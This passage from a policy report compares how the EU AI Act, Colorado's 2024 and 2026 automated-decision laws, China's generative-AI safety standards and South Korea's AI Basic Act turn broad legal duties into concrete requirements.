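| ALARP with k = 2 | No, because the limit is €200,000 |
| ALARP with k = 10 | Yes, because the limit is €1 million |

Courts rarely calculate this precisely, and many of the harms the AI Act covers are hard to price. Nobody has a good figure for the harm to an applicant whom software rejects because of their age. Deciding what is reasonable therefore also requires value judgments, and a provider that makes these judgments has a financial interest in deciding that the harm is small.

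The best argument for "as far as possible" is that it stops companies from pleading expense and makes clear that regulators won't tolerate recklessness. But this assumes that companies will ignore cost, and the experience with medical devices suggests that they don't. ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") is probably the better compromise, because it makes companies state their costs openly while still requiring them to spend more on safety than an equal weighing of costs and benefits would.

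#### What "state of the art" adds

In practice, medical-device manufacturers demonstrate that they have reduced risk as far as possible by showing that their measures are state of the art. The AI Act also refers to the "generally acknowledged state of the art". In its draft request to the standards bodies, the Commission defined this as a developed stage of technical capability based on established findings, and said it need not include the latest experimental research.

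Fraser and Bello y Villarino find the definition almost circular, because it is unclear whether technical standards must follow the state of the art or determine it. For medical devices, "state of the art" seems to mean something close to current good practice in the industry, a standard under which the tugboat owners in the 1932 radio case might have won.

Industry practice can also get worse. Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite Google's announcement in early 2023 that it would "recalibrate" how much risk from AI it would accept, a change they attribute to competition from OpenAI. If other developers had done the same, a test based on common practice could have weakened without any change in the law.

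*Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) offers a more optimistic reading, in which the acceptable level of remaining risk should fall as methods improve. For example, an AI system that balances an electricity grid might cause outages under rare conditions. If similar systems can prevent such outages, the provider probably fails the test. If nobody knows how to prevent them, the provider can argue that the risk is acceptable until somebody does.

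#### What the final Act says

The negotiators replaced "as far as possible" in the main risk management rule with the European Parliament's phrase, "as far as technically feasible". But they left out Parliament's proposed requirement that providers show that remaining risks were "reasonably judged" to be acceptable. They also limited the duty to risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information.

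Teichmann reads the final text of the AI Act as an ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") test, under which a provider can stop reducing risk when a further measure would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The Act gives this reading some support. It requires providers to strike an "appropriate balance" when choosing measures, and one of its recitals calls for measures to be proportionate as well as effective.

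However, Teichmann also reads "as far as possible", which still appears in a rule on systems that keep learning after sale, as ALARP. The Commission rejected that reading for medical devices in 2010, and the risk management article does not mention cost. Until the Court of Justice decides, a provider that omits a feasible safeguard would be unwise to justify the omission by expense alone. Its case would be stronger if it could also show that the safeguard would make the system less useful or that no comparable provider used it.

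### Why the duties start later

The Commission requested the technical standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, according to European Parliament Research. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that their technical board adopted two decisions that autumn to help the committee finish. The first citation came in October 2026, about eighteen months after the original deadline.

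By then, lawmakers had postponed the high-risk duties in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 regulation that amended the Act.

| Type of high-risk system | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The Omnibus gives the late standards as one reason for the postponement. Another reason was that member states were slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. Some countries had nobody to supervise providers, so the August 2026 date would have been difficult to keep even if the standards had been ready.

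Providers can legally comply without the missing standards, and the Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" when standards bodies fail to deliver. But a small company without specialist lawyers would have had to guess what "appropriate" meant and risk a fine. The late standards were a good reason for some delay, but they don't explain all of it.

The standards may not be ready even by the postponed dates. In November 2025 the Commission proposed starting the duties once standards or other support became available, with the new dates as the latest possible start, but the final law has fixed dates. If the standard on accuracy is still unfinished in December 2027, the hiring software company will have to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy without it.

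### Should standards bodies settle questions of rights?

Suppose software detects 90% of cancers in men and 80% in women. If a technical standard required equal detection rates, a provider could meet it by lowering the rate for men to 80%. The software would then miss another 100 cancers in every 1,000 men with the disease and help no women. Wachter calls this "leveling down" and argues that it is a serious problem under EU anti-discrimination law. In earlier research, she and her colleagues found that 13 of 20 popular fairness measures did not meet the requirements of European and British discrimination law.

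The choice of a measure is therefore partly a legal and moral decision, and Wachter objects to leaving it to CEN and CENELEC, which are unelected private bodies. Most members of the relevant working groups come from industry, while civil society groups can observe but not vote, and sometimes can't speak. Companies can help write the standards and then, for most Annex III systems, certify their own compliance. Wachter also expects the standards to avoid the hardest questions, such as how large a disparity between groups is acceptable.

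A complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, raised similar concerns. The complainant argued that big technology companies dominated the process and that the public couldn't see who sat on JTC 21 or whose interests they represented. The complainant wanted minutes and working documents published.

The European Ombudsman found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, was working to involve civil society more, and reviewed the substance of standards before approving them. She still stressed the need for openness, and the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) followed on November 27. The Commission's review answers part of Wachter's objection, since a public institution has the final say. But outsiders will find it hard to judge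 that review if they can't see which alternatives the committee rejected.

Deckenbrunnen and colleagues give a different reason not to settle everything in technical standards yet, warning that a standard written too early could become outdated and encourage companies to tick boxes instead of thinking about what the law is for. They describe a workshop on the Act's human oversight duty, in which companies, civil society groups and technical experts drafted compliance documents together. Participants found the vague wording a problem but also valued its flexibility, because it let people with different perspectives shape the result.

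The workshop suggests that people can learn from working with a vague duty, but not that the results protect anyone better. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues share some of Wachter's worries. They warn that well-funded companies can steer standards toward what is easy to build or sell and away from protecting fundamental rights, and that the benefits of learning don't justify leaving requirements vague on purpose.

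Learning also has drawbacks, including for applicants whom software wrongly rejects in the meantime. There may also be little time to learn under supervision. Each member state should have a regulatory sandbox running by August 2, 2027, only four months before the first high-risk duties apply. A company that enters on the opening day may not finish early enough for others to learn from its report.

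Standards bodies are well suited to deciding how to measure a system's errors. For instance, they could require every provider of hiring software to report error rates by age group, with a margin of error of no more than 3 percentage points. The software in the earlier example had an error rate of 20% for older applicants and 9% for younger ones. But whether employers may use such software is a question about equal treatment. Fraser and Bello y Villarino wanted regulators to give guidance on those questions, with the people affected taking part.

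## What did "reasonable care" against discrimination become in Colorado?

In 2024, Colorado passed the first broad US state law on AI in decisions about jobs, loans and housing, based on a duty to take reasonable care against discrimination. Legislators replaced it in May 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect. The new law requires companies to tell people about automated decisions and let them challenge the results, but it doesn't require anyone to look for discrimination in advance.

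### What the 2024 law required

Senate Bill 24-205 covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that made, or were a substantial factor in making, decisions about matters such as employment, education, lending, housing, insurance and health care. Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". The act defined this as unlawful differential treatment or impact based on characteristics such as age, race, sex or disability.

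A court would presume that a deployer had used reasonable care if the deployer ran a risk management program, assessed each system's impact every year and after major changes, and met the act's other requirements. The attorney general could rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that the deployer's own assessment had found the software unfairly rejecting older applicants and that nobody had acted on it. The presumption resembled the one EU providers get from following a harmonised standard.

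Deployers also had to tell people about the system, give them the principal reasons for an unfavorable decision, let them correct their data, and offer an appeal to a human where technically feasible. A deployer that discovered discrimination had 90 days to report it to the attorney general.

### Who objected, and how the start slipped

Governor Jared Polis signed the bill in May 2024 but published a letter explaining his reservations. He worried that a complicated compliance system would burden the state's technology companies. He also objected that laws against discrimination usually prohibit intentional conduct, whereas this one regulated results regardless of intent.

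The second objection was overstated. US employment law has covered some unintentional discrimination since 1971, when the Supreme Court ruled against a power company whose hiring tests excluded Black applicants without predicting job performance. Colorado's definition also covered only "unlawful" differences. The main change was that companies would have had to look for such differences before anyone complained, which is expensive for a small firm that buys its software from someone else.

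The Trump administration made a different argument in a December 2025 executive order, claiming that Colorado's law might force AI models to produce false results to avoid affecting groups differently. xAI later challenged the law in court.

The duties were originally due to start on February 1, 2026. In August 2025, after legislators failed to agree on anything more than a delay, Polis signed a bill that moved the date to June 30, 2026. Ballard Spahr's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) recounts that legislators spent two years and three sessions trying to amend the act before they passed a replacement based on a policy work group's proposal. Polis signed the replacement on May 14, 2026. The repeal doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027, so the old duties may technically have applied for the second half of 2026, although a court order in xAI's case has put enforcement on hold.

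### What the replacement requires

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* regulates automated decision-making technology (ADMT), which it defines as technology that processes personal data and computes an output used to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. The definition doesn't depend on whether the software "infers" anything, so a bank's credit scorecard is ADMT whether it uses a regression or a neural network. This avoids most of the European dispute over logistic regression. However, the bill exempts spreadsheets that need human analysis and do not use machine learning, so the dispute could return if a bank put its regression in a spreadsheet.

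The act covers education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care and essential government services, with exceptions for many insurers and health care providers. A deployer has four main duties toward the people it makes decisions about:

1. Before using the software, it must give clear notice that it does so. A prominent public notice or a link near the application form is enough.
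2. Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, such as a rejection or much worse terms, it must describe the decision and the software's role in plain language, and explain how to get more information.
3. On request, it must tell the person how to obtain the personal data used and correct factual errors. The right doesn't extend to opinions, predictions or scores.
4. On request, it must offer "meaningful human review" and reconsideration of the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

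Developers must give deployers documentation on the software's intended uses, training data and known limitations. Developers and deployers must both keep compliance records for at least three years.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. If a violation can be fixed, the company normally gets 60 days to fix it before the attorney general can sue. A company that knowingly or repeatedly violates the act can lose this grace period. The grace period ends for all companies in 2030.

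| Subject | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care | No separate duty |
| Risk management program | Required of most deployers | None |
| Impact assessment | Yearly and after major changes | None |
| Discrimination that a deployer discovers | Report it within 90 days | No duty to report |
| Notice before a decision | Required | Required, but a public notice is enough |
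| Explanation of an adverse decision | Principal reasons | The decision and the software's role |
| Correcting data | Required | Required |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |

Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* lists the duty of reasonable care, the risk programs and the impact assessments among the most controversial parts of the old law. Colorado's legislators dropped the duty, along with the programs and assessments that would have shown whether a company was meeting it. California's legislators had also dropped a duty of reasonable care for frontier models, but they kept the requirement to write a safety plan.

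#### What nobody has to look for

Suppose 200 people apply for a job, 40 of them over 50, and software picks the best 20. It picks 19 of the 160 younger applicants (11.9%) and one of the 40 older ones (2.5%). Under the 2024 act, the employer's yearly impact assessment was supposed to consider the risk of such a gap. Under the 2026 act, each of the 39 rejected older applicants receives an explanation of their own case. Even if accurate, these explanations would not include the two selection rates.

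The gap may still be illegal under existing discrimination law. The new act confirms that victims can hold both the developer and the deployer responsible under state law, each in proportion to its fault. It also voids contract terms that would make one company pay for discrimination the other committed. But someone first has to suspect a pattern that only the employer can see, and the employer has no percentages to disclose if it never calculates them.

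### When does software "materially influence" a decision?

The duties apply only if ADMT is used to "materially influence" a decision. Under the act, the output must be a "non-de minimis factor" (more than a trifling one) in the decision, and it must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* explains that this is a higher bar than in the 2024 act, which required only that the software assist with a decision and be capable of altering it.

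Legislators let the attorney general clarify the phrase with presumptions, examples and "objective indicators". In August 2026, the Colorado Department of Law set out two possible definitions of a de minimis factor in its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) and asked the public to choose between them.

Under the first, a factor is de minimis only if its effect on the outcome is "trifling, trivial, or incidental". It doesn't become de minimis just because another factor mattered more. Under the second, a factor is de minimis if it is not "a substantial factor", and it may qualify if other, independent factors played a significantly larger role.

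The difference matters for an employer that bases 80% of its decision on interviews and 20% on a software score. The employer would have duties under the first definition, because 20% is not a trivial share. It might have none under the second, because the interviews count four times as much.

Technology companies wanted a high threshold. The industry group CCIA (2026) complained in July that Colorado's statute covered far more tools than California's regulations, which apply only when software replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. The attorney general chose the second definition in a revised draft of October 6. That choice is hard to reconcile with the statute, because "de minimis" normally means too small to matter, and a factor can matter even if it is well short of substantial. The definition also brings back the phrase "substantial factor" from the 2024 act, though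 with a different meaning.

### The presumption in Rule 6.1

An applicant can't usually tell whether a recruiter relied on a score or ignored it. Rule 6.1 of the October draft therefore presumed that an output such as a rank, score or recommendation had materially influenced a decision if it met three conditions:

- it was about the person concerned
- the decision-maker reviewed it, or it determined which information the decision-maker saw
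- it was consistent with the outcome

Unlike the presumption that legislators used in 2024 to protect companies that kept the right documents, this one works against the company, which has to produce evidence to overcome it. Under the second definition as proposed in August, the evidence could show that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information, that this information supported the outcome, and that the decision-maker had the authority and expertise to decide. The October draft also recognized fixed cut-offs that an employer applies consistently, such as a minimum grade average.

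#### Does agreement show influence?

The US Chamber of Commerce argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) that the third condition "conflates correlation with causation". A trained reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as the software triggers the presumption, so the presumption applies more often as the software gets more accurate. The Chamber also feared that employers would see less point in human review. It asked the attorney general to remove the condition and look directly at the reviewer's authority, knowledge and independent work.

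The Chamber is right that agreement is weak evidence. Suppose the software recommends 10% of applicants and a recruiter who never looks at its recommendations also picks 10%. Even if their choices are completely unrelated, they will agree on

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

of applicants, mostly because both reject nearly everyone. If both are good at the job, they will agree more often still.

But under Rule 6.1, agreement alone was never enough. The decision-maker must also have seen the output or worked from information the software had screened. People tend to defer to a recommendation they have just read, and it's difficult to prove afterwards that they did. It makes sense to put the burden of proof on the employer, who controls the recruiter's notes, the time logs and the software's settings, while the applicant has only a rejection email.

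Applying the presumption wrongly also does limited harm, because it determines only whether the employer owes people an explanation and a chance of review, not whether the employer discriminated. At worst, the employer sends a letter it didn't need to send. Without the presumption, an employer could deny that its software mattered, and the attorney general would have to prove otherwise before any applicant was entitled to an explanation.

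Consumer groups thought the draft was still too generous to companies. EPIC, a privacy group that commented jointly with two others, told the October hearing that many of the rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility for harm. The second definition partly supports this view, because an employer can avoid every duty by showing that its recruiter had enough other material to look at.

#### The adopted version

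The attorney general adopted the rules on November 19, according to a recruiting newsletter, *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026). The rules were not yet final on December 3.

The presumption is now in Rule 6.2. In the wording Staney quotes, it applies when software produces "a rank, score, classification, recommendation" about a person and the deployer reviews it "before or during the decision-making process". The rule no longer seems to require that the outcome agree with the software's output. The Chamber had asked for that condition to be removed, but only as part of a narrower test. Removing it alone makes the presumption broader, because it now also applies when a recruiter sees a score and decides against it. The employer can use that disagreement as evidence to rebut the presumption.

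In a hiring example in the adopted rules, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each one's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. The employer can't rebut the presumption if the manager simply picks whoever the software ranked first and considers no other information.

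The evidence can now also include whether the decision-maker had "the time reasonably necessary" for an independent review. The phrase is still broad, but an investigator can measure how much time a reviewer had. If the employer's records show that a recruiter got through 20 applications in ten minutes, it will be hard to call the review independent.

### What counts as an explanation?

The 2026 act requires companies to describe the decision and the software's role in it, but doesn't expressly require them to give reasons. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would restore that requirement. A company would have to give the principal reasons "with specificity". It could not simply cite its internal policies, but "credit score and length of employment" would be specific enough. If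 a score was a principal reason, the company would have to disclose the score and the data behind it. For example, a landlord might have to tell a tenant that it doubled the deposit because the tenant's predicted risk of property damage was 82 out of 100, based on rental history and credit score.

Under the same draft, a company that can't accurately explain the principal reasons has broken the law. This could restrict opaque software more than anything in the act itself. A landlord who scores tenants with a neural network instead of a short equation would need a method of finding the reasons and would have to trust that it was accurate.

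The draft required explanations to be honest but did not require decisions to be fair. In one of its examples, an employer rejects an applicant because of inferences about the person's socioeconomic status, drawn from their work history and where they live. The employer satisfies the rule by telling the applicant so. Other laws determine whether it may reject people for that reason. The 2024 act would have required an employer to consider, before using the software, whether such inferences could lead to unlawful discrimination, for example because they closely correlate with race.

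Some of the objections were practical. The draft required companies to name every source of personal data, including individual data brokers, employers and courts. The Chamber called this infeasible for companies that buy data through several intermediaries, and wanted the rule to require only categories such as "public records". A category is much less useful to an applicant trying to find out which company has the wrong information.

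### What makes human review "meaningful"?

The statute defines the phrase in more detail than AI law gives most broad terms. The reviewer must be trained and have the authority to approve, change or override the decision. They must consider the available, relevant primary evidence, such as the application itself, and must not "default to the system output". They also need enough information to understand the software's purpose, its limitations and the main factors that produced the output.

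The attorney general's rules specify who may do the review and how. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the August version makes review a staffed and documented process. Where feasible, the reviewer should be neither the person who made the original decision nor that person's subordinate, and should be able to work without help from automated decision-making technology. Staney reports that under the adopted rules, AI "may not assist" in the review. The company must confirm a request within 10 days and finish the review within 45.

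The Chamber objected that Rule 8.7, which covered human review in the October draft, was more prescriptive than the statute. It claimed that the statute requires only a trained reviewer with the power to override the decision, but the statute also requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence and not to default to the software's answer. The Chamber's argument about independence is stronger, because the statute doesn't require the reviewer to be someone other than the original decision-maker. In a company with one recruiter, the only independent reviewer may be the owner, which is presumably why the August draft added "where feasible".

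The hardest requirement to check is that the reviewer must not default to the output. A reviewer who upholds a rejection may have deferred to the software or may agree with it, and it takes many cases to tell which. Suppose 10% of the rejections under review are mistakes and a careful reviewer would catch all of them. The chance that such a reviewer upholds 50 rejections in a row is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. An attorney general who found that record would have good reason to ask how the reviews were done, although the company could reply that its software makes fewer mistakes.

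Companies must offer review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which may be the most important phrase in the act. A bank that closes a few hundred accounts a year can afford to review any closure a customer disputes, but an employer with 50,000 applicants for seasonal jobs will argue that it can't afford to review every disputed rejection. Seyfarth notes that the August draft listed factors for judging commercial reasonableness and presumed in some cases that a company should offer the review. The factors make the duty easier to argue about, but they don't set a number of requests or a cost above which a company may refuse.

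### California's higher threshold

California's regulations on automated decision-making technology, which the state's privacy agency wrote under an existing privacy law, also take effect on January 1, 2027. An earlier draft covered tools that "substantially facilitate" human decisions, but the agency dropped that phrase in 2025. The final regulations cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They are narrower than New York City's law on hiring software, which also covers tools that substantially assist human decision-making.

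Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that software substantially replaces a human decision when a business uses the output without "human involvement". To count as involved, a person must

- know how to interpret and use the output
- review and analyze the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

These points are similar to the evidence that can rebut Colorado's presumption, but California uses them to define which tools its regulations cover. Colorado applies the duties first, and the employer then uses the evidence to get out of them.

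California also exempts more organizations. Its regulations apply only to businesses with annual revenue above about $28 million, those that handle the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households, and those that earn most of their revenue from selling or sharing that information. Colorado sets no minimum size and covers nonprofits.

Where California's regulations do apply, they are stricter in some ways. A business must give notice when or before it collects the personal information, and explain how the software works and what the alternative process is. It must then let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a human who can overturn it. Colorado's 2026 act doesn't give people a right to opt out, although the state's separate privacy law lets consumers opt out of some automated profiling.

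### One ranking under both laws

A recruiter uses software to rank 200 applicants, reads the top 20 files and invites the software's top five to interviews. The employer is large enough for California's regulations to apply, and the facts are the same under each state's law.

| Applicants | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| The 180 whose files nobody read | Covered, because the employer has no independent review to point to | Probably covered, because nobody analyzed anything except the rank |
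| The 15 whose files the recruiter read and rejected | Presumed covered, unless the employer proves an independent review | Not covered if the recruiter understood the ranking, analyzed the files and could have departed from it |

The software determined which applicants would be considered. The recruiter might argue that choosing to read 20 files was a human decision, but that decision set only the number of applicants. The applicant ranked 21st could have had the best file, and no one at the company would know.

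The result for the 15 depends on what the recruiter did with the files. Following the ranking exactly is suspicious but not conclusive, since the ranking may have been right. In Colorado, the employer would want notes showing why the recruiter preferred the fifth applicant to the sixth, ideally written before the recruiter saw the ranks. In California, the employer needs the recruiter to have done the same analysis, but the regulations don't presume that it was skipped.

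A Colorado employer will probably send explanations to all 195 rejected applicants, because sending 15 extra emails is less work than assembling evidence about 15 decisions. If a tenth of the 195 ask for human review and each review takes half an hour, the reviews will take a trained person about ten hours. The recruiter could have read all 180 unread files in about the same time, at just over three minutes each.

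The 180 applicants might get less in California, where an employer doesn't have to offer an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the software only to assess how well applicants would do the job, and the software does that without unlawfully discriminating. To rely on this exception safely, the employer would have to test the software for discrimination. California therefore gives employers a reason to do the testing that Colorado's 2024 law would have required. Colorado's 2026 law doesn't require it.

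### Six weeks to prepare

Companies in Colorado had about six weeks after the rules were adopted before the act took effect. Business groups at the October hearing had asked for more time, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*, and the Chamber wanted at least twelve months. The attorney general kept the January 1 date but wrote in the letter with the October draft that his office would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted.

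The Chamber replied that the promise doesn't bind future enforcement and that the letter neither defines "egregious" nor gives examples. An employer that sends its explanations on day 35 instead of day 30 is probably safe. But suppose an employer sends no explanations because it decided that its recruiter's glance at the top 20 files was an independent review. It can't tell from the letter whether that mistake would be egregious.

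## How did China, South Korea and India make general duties specific?

In Colorado, the attorney general had to work out what "materially influence" means. In China, a technical committee set numerical requirements for the government's broad duties for chatbots. South Korea's ministry added detail to its AI law by decree and then postponed the fines. India's government proposed an exact size for labels on AI-made content, but replaced it with the word "prominent" in the final rules.

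### China's pass marks for chatbots

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. Providers may not generate illegal content, such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system. They must also take "effective measures" to prevent discrimination and to improve the quality of their training data. The Interim Measures don't specify how much bad content may remain in the data or how often a chatbot may give a bad answer.

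Under Article 17, a service that can shape public opinion or mobilize people must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 worked out what the assessment should contain. Its draft, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), came out within two months of the measures taking effect. The final version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), or TC260-003, followed in February. Most of its figures reappear in a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect that November.

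Both documents list the same 31 risks.

| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violating "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting separatism, harming the national image, promoting obscenity |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, gender, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, disclosing trade secrets |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy |
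| Failing users of sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless medical information |

Before collecting data from a source such as a website, a provider must check a random sample of it. If more than 5% of the content contains any of the first 29 risks, the provider may not use that source. The provider must check again after collecting the data and then filter what it keeps. The documents also give figures for the provider's lists and tests.

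| Item | Minimum size | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords for finding bad content | 10,000, updated weekly | None |
| Questions for testing answers | 2,000, updated monthly | At least 90% of answers to 1,000 of them free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500, updated monthly | Refuses at least 95% of 300 |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | Refuses at most 5% of 300 |
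| Training data checked by hand | 4,000 random items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data checked by software | 10% of the total | At least 98% acceptable |

The figures don't all have the same force. The 2025 technical standard sets the 5% limit and the 90% pass mark in its main text, but the list sizes and refusal rates are in an appendix marked "for reference".

#### One test, from sample to verdict

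Suppose a company draws 1,000 questions at random from its bank of 2,000. Its staff read the model's answers and find at least one of the 31 risks in 70 of them, so 93% are acceptable. The company then uses software to check the answers to another 1,000 random questions. The software flags 85, so 91.5% are acceptable. Both results are above 90%.

Next, the company tests the model on 300 questions it should refuse and 300 it should answer. The model refuses 291 of the first set, which meets the minimum of 285, but it also refuses 24 of the second, which exceeds the maximum of 15. The appendix's method requires every result to be satisfactory, so the company must record the model's output as non-compliant.

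The model failed because it was too cautious. The questions it should answer must include some on China's political system, culture, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss politics.

#### What the percentages leave out

The 90% pass mark applies to all the risks combined. The bank needs only 50 questions on promoting terrorism or extremism, so a random sample of 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 would include about 25 of them. A model could answer all 25 unacceptably and still score 97.5% if its other answers were acceptable. Every failure also counts equally, so an insult about someone's home province lowers the score as much as praise for a massacre.

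The provider writes its own questions, so it can get a better score by writing easier ones. A model that gives acceptable answers 89% of the time would also pass a single test of 1,000 questions by chance about one time in six. And a fixed list of questions doesn't capture everything real users can do, such as rewording a request until the model answers.

The percentages also depend on broad words. Two reviewers may disagree about whether an answer harms "the national image", and one of the 31 risks is any other content that laws and administrative regulations prohibit. Companies must write procedures for identifying each risk, but these can differ between companies.

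There are no figures for catastrophic risks. In 2024 TC260 told providers to pay close attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to the possible use of AI to make malware or biological and chemical weapons. It set no test for these dangers, and none of them appears by name among the 31 risks. Developers' safety frameworks in California and Europe deal mainly with such dangers, but have no common pass marks.

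The 2024 text required providers to take measures such as suspending service when a user entered illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row or five times in a day. A teacher preparing a lesson on extremism could have reached that limit in minutes. Under the 2025 text, each provider sets its own limit and announces it to users.

#### Why a voluntary technical standard matters

The 2025 document is formally a recommended technical standard. TC260's earlier text let a provider use different measures if it could prove they were equally safe. But providers were supposed to submit an assessment report when they filed a service, and the Standardization Administration of China intends the 2025 standard to support filing and registration. A company that wants to launch a chatbot in China therefore has good reason to meet the figures.

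Under the 2024 text, a provider could assess itself or hire an outside agency. If it assessed itself, its legal representative and the people responsible for safety and legality had to sign the report. A company building on someone else's foundation model had to choose one already on file, so a small firm couldn't avoid the system by using an unregistered model.

Meeting the figures doesn't guarantee approval. The *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that officials were also testing companies' models with their own questions. In the EU, by contrast, the law presumes that a company complies if it follows a harmonised standard.

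Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei helped to draft the 2025 text, including its pass marks, along with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. CSET, which translated the text, thinks it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are when Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

### When does a user depend on a chatbot?

In December 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, released draft rules on human-like AI services and invited comments until January 25, 2026. The draft covered services offered to the public that simulate human personality, thinking and communication, and that interact with users emotionally. It would clearly cover a companion chatbot, but a customer service bot that apologizes warmly is a borderline case.

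Providers would have to assess users' emotions and how much they depend on the service, and take "necessary measures" if they found extreme emotions or addiction. The draft didn't give a measurable definition of dependence, such as hours of use or symptoms. Someone who talks to a chatbot for four hours a day may be neglecting friends or practicing a language. The provider would have to judge which, partly from private conversations that the draft also required it to protect.

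Some of the draft's other duties were much more exact. After two hours of continuous use, the service would have to remind the user to take a break. If a user explicitly mentioned suicide, a person would have to take over the conversation. A service with a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users would need a security assessment.

The two-hour reminder has the same limitation as California's three-hour reminder for minors, because both appear whether or not the user is dependent. That also makes them easy to check. To set a pass mark for dependence, like the ones for chatbot answers, regulators would first need a reliable way to recognize it.

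### South Korea's decree and its missing fines

South Korea's National Assembly combined 19 bills into one AI law in December 2024, according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The law, the *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), is better known as the AI Basic Act and took effect on January 22, 2026.

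The act defines "high-impact AI" as a system that could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and is used in one of the areas the act lists. These include energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear safety, criminal investigations, loans and hiring. The government can add areas by decree.

President Lee Jae Myung signed the enforcement decree on January 21, the day before the law took effect (Digital Policy Alert, *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*). Companies had seen a draft in November. Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* that the Ministry of Science and ICT had rejected calls to suspend the duties and kept the decree largely as drafted.

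Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* reports that the ministry also prepared notices on how to comply, as well as guidelines with examples, checklists and forms. The guidelines are the most detailed, but they aren't binding, and Eichen, in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, expects them to change.

Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) sets out the main duties and the first penalty for breaking each one.

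| Duty | Who has it | First penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users in advance that a service uses AI | Providers of high-impact or generative AI | Fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| Label AI-generated output | Providers of generative AI | Order to correct the breach |
| Plan for risks, explain the AI, protect users, have people supervise it, and keep records for five years | Providers of high-impact AI | Order to correct the breach |
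| Appoint a representative in South Korea | Large foreign providers with no office there | Fine of up to 30 million won |

A provider that ignores a correction order can also be fined. For a company with a trillion won in annual revenue, the maximum fine is 0.003% of that revenue. That revenue level is one of the thresholds for having to appoint a representative.

#### Three conditions for a very large model

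A separate duty applies to developers of very large models, who must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and report the results to the minister. A model is covered only if it meets all three conditions in the decree:

- its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it
- it uses cutting-edge technology
- it is likely to have a widespread and significant impact on fundamental rights

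South Korea uses the American compute threshold. In California, exceeding it is enough to make a general-purpose model a frontier model, but in South Korea a developer can still argue that its model is no longer cutting-edge. Officials can therefore exclude outdated models without changing the threshold, but they can't use the other two conditions to add a highly capable model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train. This gap may matter more than the flexibility, because Anthropic's Jared Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that the company had used under 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year.

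#### Which label goes on which output?

South Korea's labeling rules depend on how easily the output could deceive someone. A deepfake, such as a realistic video of a politician taking a bribe, needs a label that people can clearly recognize, and the provider must consider users' age, among other things. An animated web comic can carry an invisible digital watermark instead, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI framework act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*. A provider that relies on a machine-readable mark must also tell users in text or audio that AI made the content.

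The ministry's guidance also distinguishes output that stays inside a service from output that users can download or share. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* explains that a chatbot or game can disclose its use of AI through a logo or pop-up, while downloaded or shared content needs clearer labeling. The stricter requirement makes sense because someone who receives a video in a private message doesn't see the pop-up in the app that made it.

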